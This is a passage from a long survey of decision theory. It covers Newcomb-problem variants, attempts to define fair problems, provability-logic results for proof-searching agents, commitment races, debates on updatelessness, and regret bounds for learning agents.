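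Another reader made this precise with two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a code comment giving each program's name. Suppose the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice must take one box, because the simulated program had exactly her code and information. Bob sees that his code differs from the simulated code and takes both. The same two programs can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program faces a near-copy with a different name, so their situations match and they reach the same answer.

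This trick works only if the predictor reveals the code. If she says only that the simulated agent ran some version of TDT, neither Alice nor Bob can rule out being the simulation. drnickbone also worried that programs that distinguish themselves from others so readily would end up cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. The trick doesn't help Alice, who still does worse than every other agent in the puzzle.

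In another variant, the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. She fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. Each theory is equally likely to be simulated, so it is hard to say that she discriminates against either. The payoffs to an agent depend on what its own theory and the other theory recommend:

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
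|---|---|---|
| Own theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so a TDT agent averages $500,000 and a CDT agent averages $501,000. (Commenters gave slightly different figures because they halved the $1,000 in box A or added it to the wrong agent's total.) If TDT copied CDT, it would close the gap only by reducing both agents' payoffs to $1,000. The table also shows that CDT agents would average $499,000 more if CDT recommended one box, whatever TDT recommends. One commenter said that CDT makes a mistake here but loses less money from it than TDT does.

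A later version doesn't name any theory. The predictor picks an agent at random from a large population, simulates it, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. With the usual prizes, a TDT agent takes one box if more than one in a thousand agents in the population share its procedure. An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more from the same predictor than one that takes only box B.

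Readers also objected to how the predictor in the ten-box problem handles ties. When an opponent punishes whatever the agent is likely to do, the usual remedy is to choose at random, but this fails here because the predictor breaks exact ties in a way that everyone can foresee. One reader proposed making her estimate the probabilities from repeated simulations. Chance variation would then make some box look least likely, and nobody could foresee which. drnickbone answered that she could treat the boxes as tied whenever a billion runs showed no significant difference, or could analyse the program and prove that the probabilities were equal. The proof might be hard to find, but the puzzle doesn't forbid it.

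The ten-box recipe also works against any other theory, provided a rival has the resources to simulate it. Commenters compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom still leaves another true statement unproved. Similarly, someone can add the right answer for TDT's ten boxes to TDT, but a predictor can then simulate the amended theory.

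### Attempts to define a fair problem

Both puzzles seem to meet Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions for a fair problem, which counts against the obvious response of excluding them as unfair. In the first, any agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and any agent that takes both gets $1,001,000.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a simpler difficulty of the same kind. A host has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair, but they don't have a definition of fairness that excludes it.

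Fairness is hard to define here. If the copy turns left, the host punishes everybody who turns left, whatever their procedure, just as everybody who turned left would suffer if that road were flooded. A definition based only on which acts lead to which payoffs therefore can't distinguish the host from the flood. A definition based on why the host punishes left turns can, because his reasoning includes a copy of the agent's procedure. But Newcomb's predictor also has a model of the agent's procedure, and FDT's defenders need her to count as fair.

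Yudkowsky and Soares suggest matching the copy to the player, and so comparing the FDT agent's result in "act differently from an FDT agent" with the CDT agent's result in "act differently from a CDT agent". Every player then loses to the host unless it can randomise in a way the copy doesn't share. The first 2012 puzzle becomes the ordinary Newcomb problem, and no player has more than a 10% chance of winning in the puzzle with ten boxes.

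The suggestion works when the problem's description names the copied theory. In general, someone would have to find every part of a problem that amounts to a copy of a procedure, even if its code looks different. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares say it remains unclear how to do the conversion in a principled way, or whether every problem has a counterpart for every theory.

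Even their opening example depends on such a conversion. Two psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. FDT twins cooperate and CDT twins defect, so FDT appears to win by $999,000. But if the CDT agent plays against the FDT agent's twin, and the twin still believes it is playing its own double, the twin cooperates and the CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. These are the payoffs of the first 2012 puzzle. Anyone who thinks FDT wins the twin game therefore needs a reason to give each player its own twin.

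Readers of the 2012 post proposed other definitions of a fair problem. One suggested that a problem is fair if an agent that reached the same decision by an equally predictable coin toss would get the same payoff, but withdrew this because it would exclude prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player responds to whether the agent is trying to predict them. The test also wouldn't have excluded the first puzzle, since the predictor pays a coin-tosser by the same rule. Another reader proposed excluding simulations of a particular theory but allowing simulations of whichever agent is playing, and conceded that simulations of a particular theory might be impossible to recognise.

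### Skalse's two boxes

Joar Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) presents a version with no simulation and little story. Let XDT be any decision theory that always permits at least one act. An agent may take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows this rule.

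| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT agent gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, an XDT agent might happen to take the transparent box and do as well as the rival, but following XDT doesn't guarantee it. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the person filling the box can also specify the prior.

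In this case, the boxes have the same contents and each act has the same effect for every agent, so two-boxers can't give their usual reply that Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers better options. Whoever fills the box needs to work out only what XDT recommends, not what the agent will do. Working out what XDT recommends must be possible if anyone can follow XDT.

An LDT agent facing the version built for LDT takes the transparent box. It reasons that if its procedure permitted taking the opaque box, that box would be empty. By its own theory, it was right to take the $1,000, but with a different procedure it would have got $2,000.

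Skalse considers the reply that XDT and its rival don't face the same problem. He distinguishes three ways two situations can match: they can have the same states, acts, consequences and utilities; the agents can have made the same observations; or the agents can assign the same probability to every proposition. An XDT agent and its rival match in the first two ways. But if each knows which theory it follows, they will assign different probabilities to the opaque box's contents given that they take it. Someone who requires matching probabilities can therefore refuse to compare their winnings.

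This reply would undermine an argument that LDT's supporters draw from Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who know their own theories can predict their own choices, so they expect box B to contain different amounts. By the reply's reasoning, they too would be facing different problems, and the one-boxer's extra $999,000 would no longer show that its theory does better.

XDT's defender could say instead that taking the transparent box is correct because $1,000 is the most an XDT agent can get. But the rival who takes the opaque box and leaves with $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. Rationality would then depend on which theory an agent already follows. Skalse doubts that anyone can spell this out without falling back on the idea that the two agents face different problems.

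### Results for agents that search for proofs

The arguments so far are informal and don't define "theory" or "problem" exactly. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on UDT, defined both in provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a system of axioms can prove. The agent and its world are both programs. The world-program can run the agent to find out what it does, but if the agent also ran the world-program, each would wait forever for the other. The agent therefore searches for proofs about the world's code.

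Fallenstein's version of UDT searches for proofs from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. It starts with the best outcome and checks each act in turn for a proof that "I do this act" implies "I get this outcome". If it finds one, it does that act. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if no proof exists for any outcome, it does a default act. The agent is idealised because it must know when no proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always determine.

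Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the usual idea of fairness. The theorems require slightly more, that the logic can prove the problem is extensional.

Even so, every theory T has an "evil" problem that is provably fair in this sense. The world-program computes what T would do in this problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. Fallenstein used a standard theorem about self-reference to show that such a program exists. T gets the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best, so no theory of this type is optimal in every fair problem.

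Fallenstein's positive result is that for every provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that makes UDT optimal in that problem. The agent then gets the best outcome that any agent could get. The proof goes as follows:

1. In a fair problem, each act leads to one fixed outcome, whoever does it.
2. Write the complete list of acts and outcomes as axioms and add them to PA. They are all true.
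3. The agent can now prove that some act leads to the best attainable outcome.
4. It can't find a proof that promises more. If it did, it would do the act in question, and since its axioms are true it would get an outcome that no agent can get.
5. It therefore does an act that leads to the best attainable outcome.

The theorem allows different axioms for each problem and doesn't provide one agent for all of them. Adding the answer to UDT's evil problem to UDT creates a new agent, which the old problem no longer targets but which has an evil problem of its own. An agent that starts with the complete list of acts and outcomes also has little left to work out. A later improvement partly answers this objection, because the extra axioms need only state, in sufficiently many layers, that PA is consistent, though the number of layers still depends on the problem.

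One commenter suggested that the rival in an evil problem has no better theory and only thinks for longer, since it has to work out UDT's choice before making its own. If so, telling the UDT agent what the rival does should remove the rival's advantage. He then noticed that it doesn't in the first 2012 puzzle, with UDT in place of TDT. Suppose the UDT agent and the predictor's simulated agent both hear that a CDT agent would take both boxes. If UDT responded by taking both boxes, the simulated agent would have done so too, and box B would be empty. The UDT agent therefore still takes one box and gets $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

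Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers worlds that run the agent. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found that it doesn't extend to worlds where the outcome depends on proofs about the agent, as it might when another player reasons that way. In one such world, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action a there. In another, it is good if PA proves that the agent takes some other action there. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that never takes a succeeds in the second, but no agent of Fallenstein's type succeeds in both.

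To succeed in both worlds, the agent would need PA to prove that the agent acts differently in them. The agent's acts depend entirely on which statements PA can prove. If PA were inconsistent, it could prove every statement, so the agent's proof searches would give the same results in both worlds and the agent would act the same way. A proof that the agent acts differently would therefore also be a proof that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

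The obstacle arises partly because the predictor is weak. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers the same pair of worlds with PA+100, a stronger system that adds a hundred layers of consistency assumptions. An agent can then succeed in both worlds by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. This resolves LaVictoire's example, but it isn't a general optimality theorem for problems with several reasoning players.

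### Does the fairness condition assume the conclusion?

Suppose a problem is fair if everyone who does the same act gets the same payoff. This condition doesn't favour any theory, and it excludes the mind reader but keeps Newcomb's problem. Under this definition, though, an LDT agent can regret its procedure in a fair problem. The simulated-agent puzzles, the copy-punishing host, Skalse's boxes and the evil problems all meet the condition, and in each of them an LDT agent that knew the problem was coming would pay to be a different kind of agent.

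The claim looks much easier to defend if every copy in a problem must be a copy of whoever is playing. The payoffs then depend on the output of the player's own procedure, and an agent following LDT chooses the best output. But a two-boxer has little reason to accept this comparison, because it changes the forecast whenever it changes the player's theory. Defenders of CDT and LDT disagree about whether an agent should evaluate its choice that way, so anyone who uses the stricter condition to argue against CDT assumes most of what they are trying to show.

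The criticism is stronger against EDT. In the termite problem, the letter-writer responds only to what the homeowner herself would do, and an EDT agent would still pay to have its mail stopped. A CDT agent wouldn't, so the criticism of EDT doesn't depend on accepting LDT's treatment of the forecast.

The stricter condition also excludes some opponents that agents might plausibly meet. One commenter on the 2012 post imagined a trading program that starts up in a market where hundreds of near-identical copies are already running. Someone could study those copies and set her prices by what they usually do, without checking whom she is trading with each time. This is roughly what drnickbone's predictor does, and a trader with an unusual program could profit at the copies' expense.

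## Opponents that respond to what the agent knows or can compute, from 2011

An opponent can profit from how an agent thinks without copying its program, and without a good computer. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev posted a variant of Newcomb's problem on LessWrong as *Example decision theory problem*, with credit to Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent version. The predictor has a weak computer. The agent has a powerful one, along with the predictor's source code. LessWrong's readers call the problem "agent simulates predictor". An agent that uses all its power loses as follows:

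1. It runs the predictor's program and learns her forecast, so it knows whether box B is full.
2. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but she can see that it will go through steps 1 and 2 whatever she forecasts. She forecasts "both boxes" and leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to carry out step 1 has to reason about the forecast in general terms. If it follows LDT, it treats the forecast as depending on its own output and takes only box B. If the predictor can follow that reasoning, the agent gets $1,000,000.

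A CDT agent gets $1,000 however fast its computer is, while a UDT agent loses the million only if its computer is fast enough to calculate the predictor's output. Under Dai's rule, the agent asks what would follow from each output its program might return. Once it has calculated that the predictor's program returns "both boxes", it treats that fact as fixed whichever output it considers, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The value of the information is therefore $1,000 − $1,000,000 = −$999,000. An agent that foresaw the encounter would pay up to $999,000 for a slower computer.

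The story is consistent, though some readers thought it contradicted itself because the predictor foresees what the agent does, while the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever the agent did. The predictor makes only one forecast, and it is correct. The agent's assumption is about what the forecast would have been if the agent had acted differently, so nothing that happens can refute it.

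LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects posts on the problem, including one in which Chris Leong asks whether it is fair. The problem is fairer than the puzzles about simulated TDT agents, because the predictor models whoever is playing and a powerful agent can get the million if it predictably takes one box. But the predictor may be too weak to follow an intricate argument for one-boxing. If she leaves box B empty whenever she can't tell what the agent will do, two agents that both take one box can get different payoffs because they reasoned differently.

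### The condition that fails

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue for choosing policies on the grounds that an agent that does so should never do worse than one that updates on its observations. The first agent can always pick the policy that responds to observations as the updating agent would, but the updating agent can't always act as if it had chosen a policy.

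A footnote adds the assumption that there is some way of identifying which things the agent observes. The agent gets the simulated forecast from its own calculations, while it is still ranking the policies, so the forecast doesn't count as an observation. Running the simulation breaks the fixed-prior condition of the policy version of Good's theorem, because an agent that runs it ranks its policies by different probabilities from one that doesn't.

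The obvious repair is to treat the simulation's result as an observation. The agent would choose a policy, such as "take only box B whatever the simulation shows", before running the simulation. A predictor who could verify this would fill the box, and the agent would lose nothing by seeing the result. But the agent would have to stop calculating and choose before it learned the forecast, and the early formal versions of UDT did not include a point at which to stop.

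*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post that the user orthonormal revised in May 2015, shows that computing power isn't the only thing that matters. In its two models, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent works like Fallenstein's version of UDT, starting its search with the best payoff, $1,001,000. The predictor fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box.

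| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Short proofs from ZFC | All proofs from PA | Only B | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All proofs from PA | Short proofs from ZFC | Both | $1,000 |

ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory. It can prove that everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves about whole numbers is true.

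When the agent uses ZFC, it can quickly prove that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. The predictor fills the box exactly when such a PA proof exists, so the agent finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that any act pays more, so it takes only box B. The predictor, whose search is unlimited, eventually proves this and fills the box.

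With the axioms swapped, the agent has time to retrace the predictor's whole search. If the predictor filled the box, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor left it empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that any act pays more, so the agent again takes both. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

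An agent that uses PA also can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it has no guarantee that the predictor's forecasts are right. One commenter thought two-boxing might be reasonable for such an agent. He was still worried that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and doesn't prove it would pay $1,000,000. Neither model includes an agent that trusts the predictor and can also run her program, which is the harder case in Slepnev's story.

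Extra computing power can hurt a player in bargaining too. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a powerful program that simulates its opponent and then writes the best reply. The other can't simulate anything, but it knows how the powerful player chooses, so it writes $9. The powerful player's best reply is $1, so it writes that. It would have paid up to $4 beforehand to bind itself to writing $5, if the weaker player could have verified this and responded by writing $5 too.

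### A digit of pi in place of a coin

The same difficulty arises in counterfactual mugging if the predictor replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose she asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit is even. If it is odd, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she predicts the agent would have paid if told it was even. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely. A policy of paying is worth $4,950, as in Nesov's original game.

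The choice of prior is fairly clear for a coin, since everyone would have given tails a probability of 50% before the toss. The digit, however, could never have turned out differently. A perfect reasoner has always known it and, if it is even, values a policy of paying at −$100. An ordinary agent can go from valuing the policy at $4,950 to valuing it at −$100 without observing anything, just by calculating for long enough. If it would then refuse to pay, it should pay up to $4,950 not to do the calculation.

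The agent can have reason to pay the predictor even if it thinks the digit is probably even. If q is its prior probability that the digit is odd, paying is worth q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive if q is above about 1%. Most people would be less willing to pay a predictor who said she would have given them $10,000 if two and two had made five. Someone who would pay in the case of the trillionth digit but not in this one has to say where the line between such cases falls. The tenth digit of pi, for example, is as fixed as the trillionth, but many people have memorised it.

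The prior needs to contain some logical facts, because an agent that knew no arithmetic couldn't work out that a policy of paying was worth $4,950, or rank its policies at all. But if the prior contains everything the agent could calculate, it contains the digit and, in Slepnev's problem, the predictor's forecast.

As a compromise, the agent can calculate for a fixed time, choose a policy, and treat everything it calculates afterwards as an observation. A short limit keeps it ignorant of the forecast but makes it more likely to misjudge its policies. A longer limit helps it judge them better, but the agent may then simulate the predictor by accident. No single limit works against every predictor, because some predictors are simpler than others. In September 2023, Dai published a post titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

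### Chicken and the race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Agent drives on | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the agent sees that its opponent has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, it swerves, because swerving gets it −1 and driving on gets it −10. An opponent who knows that the agent will look and respond therefore throws out her wheel and gets 0. If the agent had visibly thrown out its own wheel first, it would have got 0 and she would have got −1, so the chance to commit before she does is worth 1 to the agent. Similarly, the informed player in Osborne's game lost because her opponent knew what she would see.

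Kokotajlo (2019) called the general pattern a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He describes agents that choose acts only for their consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Such agents would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each benefits from committing early, when it knows least.

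Committing early isn't always the better choice, however. Suppose each driver either commits to driving on without looking, or looks first and gives way to an opponent who has committed. If both look, both swerve. With r for the chance that the opponent commits without looking, the agent's options are worth:

Commit: −10r

Look first: −r − 0.5 × (1 − r) = −0.5 − 0.5r

Committing is better only if r is below 1/19, or about 5%. The choice between committing and looking has the same structure as Chicken, since each driver wants to commit if the other won't, and they crash if both underestimate r.

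Kokotajlo's example of such a crash involves two AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The rules often give different answers, so each system can make a demand that it considers fair but the other is committed to fighting. Kokotajlo isn't certain that any of this will be a serious problem, although he thinks software could bind itself much more credibly than people can.

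He also points out that whether a commitment is early depends on what each agent has learnt about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a CDT agent refuses to commit even though it still has time. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if studying a copy of the agent's original code makes him confident that it will pay. After he copies the code but before he decides, the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

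A CDT agent thinks the rewrite can't affect what the copy does. It expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, and being unable to pay would then cost it an extra $50 million. It therefore declines the rewrite, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. An agent that treats the copy's choice as the output of its own procedure accepts the rewrite. The researcher foresees this from the old code and leaves the agent alone.

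*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed in April 2025 that an agent can avoid races by not thinking about its opponent until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that resisting influence was easy. The revised claim is that if two commitments conflict only slightly, the proposed solution can stop the conflict from growing into a disaster.

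### An opponent who can't be moved

An updateless agent in Chicken can watch its opponent throw out her steering wheel and still drive on, if that is part of the best policy under its prior, so it doesn't have to avoid looking. This works well against an opponent who has predicted the policy and would rather swerve than crash, but badly against one who drives on regardless.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), calculate how the agent should balance the two. The opponent moves first and predicts the agent perfectly. With probability p she is "crazy" and always drives on. Otherwise she is normal and drives on only if she predicts that the agent will respond by swerving. The agent sees her move but can't see which type she is. It always drives on if she swerves, so it has two policies to compare:

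Always drive on: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

Swerve if she drives on: −1

If the agent's policy is to swerve, both types of opponent drive on and the agent gets −1. If its policy is to always drive on, it crashes into the crazy type and gets 0 against the normal type. An updateless agent therefore always drives on if p is below 10%.

Suppose p is 5%, so that always driving on is worth −0.5. A normal opponent foresees this policy and swerves, so when the agent sees its opponent drive on, it can infer that she is the crazy type. It still drives on, knowing that it will get −10, which is 9 worse than the −1 it would get by swerving. It ignores what it has seen, like the agent who takes Left in the Bomb problem and dies. On average, the policy loses the agent 0.45 a game against crazy opponents and gains it 0.95 against normal ones, so the policy is good by the agent's prior.

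The prior may be wrong, though. If half of all opponents are crazy, the policy averages −5 a game, while an agent that responded to what it saw would get −1. An updateless agent could have chosen a policy of giving way after enough crashes, but only if that policy had the highest expected value under its prior. If two updateless agents with optimistic priors meet, both get −10, because each has committed to not giving way on the assumption that hardly any opponents are immovable.

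### The 2024 exchange between Soto and Yudkowsky

In February 2024, Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* drew a general conclusion from such cases, in response to people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. Soto argued that every agent faces a trade-off. Letting its acts depend on a piece of information helps it respond better to the world, but gives anyone who controls or predicts that information some control over the agent. Ignoring the information prevents this kind of manipulation, but sometimes leads the agent into a conflict that the information would have helped it avoid.

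Soto thinks an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on the information, an opponent can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent decided in advance and is updateless.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as refusing to learn or fearing information. In his view, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this can look at anything, because what it learns never puts it in conflict with its past self or with versions of itself that might have observed something else. He allowed one exception, where another agent punishes it just for having learnt something, even though the punisher loses by doing so.

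Soto agreed that an updateless agent needn't avoid information and said he had called it frightened only for illustration. But the agent must still decide, from its prior, which of its future acts should depend on which information. He knew of no rule for this that works whatever the agent believes. Agents with different priors will therefore choose different policies, some of which will conflict. He hadn't seen a convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on beliefs that let them cooperate.

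Yudkowsky's reply is right about the value that an agent with a fixed prior assigns to information, and the policy version of Good's theorem supports him. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent does as well *by its prior* as it would have done without the observation. An agent with a poor prior can still lose 4 a game to immovable opponents, which was Soto's worry. The theorem also doesn't cover information that arrives while the agent is still working out what its prior implies.

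Soto gave another reason to doubt that intelligence would solve the problem. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty, so a clever enough system will manage them. Others, such as beating a copy of oneself at Go, get harder as one improves. He thinks reliable cooperation is more like the second kind, because cleverer players find better ways to cheat as well as better ways to prevent cheating.

One commenter hoped for a proof that some decision theory never calculates a negative value of information. Failing that, he suggested designing software that ignores whatever it would be harmful to act on. A program could do its thinking in a sealed compartment that returned only true and useful conclusions. If it calculated a negative value for some information, someone could use the details to find where it was going to misuse that information and correct its policy there. At worst, the program should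 always be able to do what it would have done without the information.

Soto answered that this might work for particular priors but can't work for every prior, because that would require an agent that was updateless about everything, and nobody wants an agent that never learns. The suggested compartment also needs a rule for what counts as useful, and an opponent who can predict the rule can respond to it. In Slepnev's problem, the compartment would have to withhold the predictor's forecast. But a predictor who knew the compartment always did this would fill the box, and the forecast would then be worth $1,000 to an agent that could see it without her knowing.

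The commenter also thought an updateless agent should sometimes drive on against a committed opponent, just often enough to make her wish she had cooperated. With the payoffs in the table, an opponent who could get −0.5 by cooperating has no reason to commit if the agent drives on more than 5% of the time. If she commits regardless, a 5% chance of driving on lowers the agent's average payoff from −1 to −1.45, a much smaller loss than from always driving on. As Soto objected, the deterrent depends on her accepting the agent's idea of a fair outcome. She might have resolved to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed too much from hers.

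Another commenter proposed that an agent update on whatever it calculates and stay updateless about whatever it observes. The agent would then have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, but it would lose when a predictor based her game on a digit of pi. The commenter accepted this because he doubted that such games would be common. Soto replied that disputes between bargainers can have the same structure, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. He also doubted that the boundary between logical and empirical facts is sharp. Soto and Abram Demski had earlier tried to build a theory around an agent that gradually learns logical facts, but it also left open exactly which facts the agent should update on.

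### Agents that revise their priors

An agent with sensible probabilities can still overlook a possibility. Macé and colleagues call an agent open-mindedly updateless if it revises its prior whenever it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent uses its present standards to judge what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior, among those still available. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy.

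In their version of Chicken, the agent has never considered that an opponent might be crazy, so it plans to drive on whatever happens and expects to get 0. Then its opponent drives on, and the agent realises that she might be crazy. If it decides that it should have given this a probability of 50% from the start, its old policy is now worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so it swerves.

A normal opponent can predict this. She would swerve against a closed-minded agent, but she drives on against an open-minded one to make it think of crazy opponents. The agent then gets −1 from her instead of 0. She benefits from bringing crazy opponents to the agent's attention, but she doesn't deceive it, since such opponents really are possible.

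Whether the new idea harms the agent depends on which prior is used to calculate its expected payoff. The idea lowers that payoff by 1 under the old prior, which leaves out crazy opponents, but raises it by 4 under the revised prior, because an agent that had never had the idea would have driven on and averaged −5. The policy theorem can't settle the question, since it assumes a single prior.

Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. This agent always drives on, so normal opponents can't exploit it, but it crashes into crazy ones. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can both always follow its revised prior and always avoid this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept an exploitable agent.

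An open-minded agent may therefore regret its procedure. Macé and colleagues say it might want to bind itself to a known policy if staying open-minded takes more computation, if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to an agent that can change its mind. The last case is common in commitment races, because opponents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily.

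Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an updateless agent can also go wrong by failing to learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose Nesov's predictor returns every week to ask for $100, each time because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, she would have paid the agent $10,000 every week in which she predicted that the agent would pay on tails. A UDT agent pays each time, because its prior still gives heads a 50% probability. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000, and it intends to keep paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel less comfortable as the weeks pass, and even less comfortable if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

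He also questions whether UDT recommends paying even once. Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward any agent whose policy is to refuse such requests on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay. This agent resembles one whose prior includes No-mega, but Demski uses the example to make a point about learning. Even if the agent has overwhelming evidence that it lives on Earth, it still refuses, because it never removes Lizard World from its calculation. A prior broad enough to let an agent learn almost anything will probably contain many such possibilities.

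As one remedy, he considers letting each observation enter the prior after a delay. The agent would pay the weekly predictor for a while, then treat the coin's result as settled and stop. But before the toss, an agent that expected this would prefer to bind itself to keep paying. It would also pay to keep the result out of its prior for as long as possible. The remedy therefore brings back both procedure regret and negative values of information, though only for predictors who continue past the delay.

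Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who argues that any agent that updates has a reason to make itself updateless. He answers that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved a "tiling theorem" for UDT, which would show that a UDT agent would want to remain one and choose successors that also follow UDT. He expects an agent with a broad prior to modify itself out of ignorance, and thinks a rational agent could notice UDT's failure to learn as easily as he can.

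The critic also insists that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski replies that an agent can reasonably trust someone else's beliefs more than its own if it doesn't yet know those beliefs in detail. Suppose people wanted to build an AI system that used their prior, but could only narrow that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the system to find out which candidate was right and update on the answer, even if they wanted it to be updateless about everything else.

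Demski has also considered treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain. The agent might then give up $100 a few times to benefit the possibility of heads, but not indefinitely, since a fair bargain wouldn't let one possibility keep taking from another. He wondered in 2024 whether this was connected with geometric averages, and he published a post called *Geometric UDT* in November 2025. LessWrong's summary of the subject, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, still says UDT "in some senses, does not learn". In his 2024 post, Demski described it as an open problem whether a prior can be rich enough to learn from and still leave out every Lizard World.

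## Regret bounds for agents that learn, from 2019

Demski's complaint about UDT was that an agent that always acts on its original prior may never learn. Computer scientists who study learning ask less of the prior. They let an agent start out ignorant and face a long run of similar problems, and they try to prove a limit on how much its mistakes cost. They call this cost regret. In this sense, regret is an amount that an outsider can calculate, whether or not the agent wishes it had acted differently:

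regret = total payoff of the best alternative in a comparison class − the learner's own total payoff

The comparison class is a list of alternative policies, often just one for each possible act, which repeats that act in every round. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, and stays constant if total regret grows in proportion to T.

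### What the opponent would have done

The payoff of an alternative depends on how the opponent would have responded to it, but external regret holds the opponent's actual moves fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret, which counts the opponent's responses to the alternative from the first round on.

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem T times against a perfect predictor, and treat the contents of box B as her moves. The amounts per round are:

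| What the learner always does | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The learner in the top row finds box B empty every time. If box B had stayed empty, taking only that box would have earned nothing, so the learner has no external regret. But if the learner had always taken only box B, the predictor would have filled that box every time, so the learner's policy regret over T rounds is $999,000 × T.

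For a single choice, external regret matches the amount of regret a CDT agent has, and policy regret matches an LDT agent's.

No learner can keep both external regret and policy regret low here. If it takes only box B in a fraction x of the rounds, its external regret averages $1,000 × x per round and its policy regret averages $999,000 × (1 − x). An algorithm whose average external regret shrinks to zero must therefore one-box in a fraction of rounds that also shrinks to zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues more generally that external regret has no natural interpretation if the opponent adapts to the learner.

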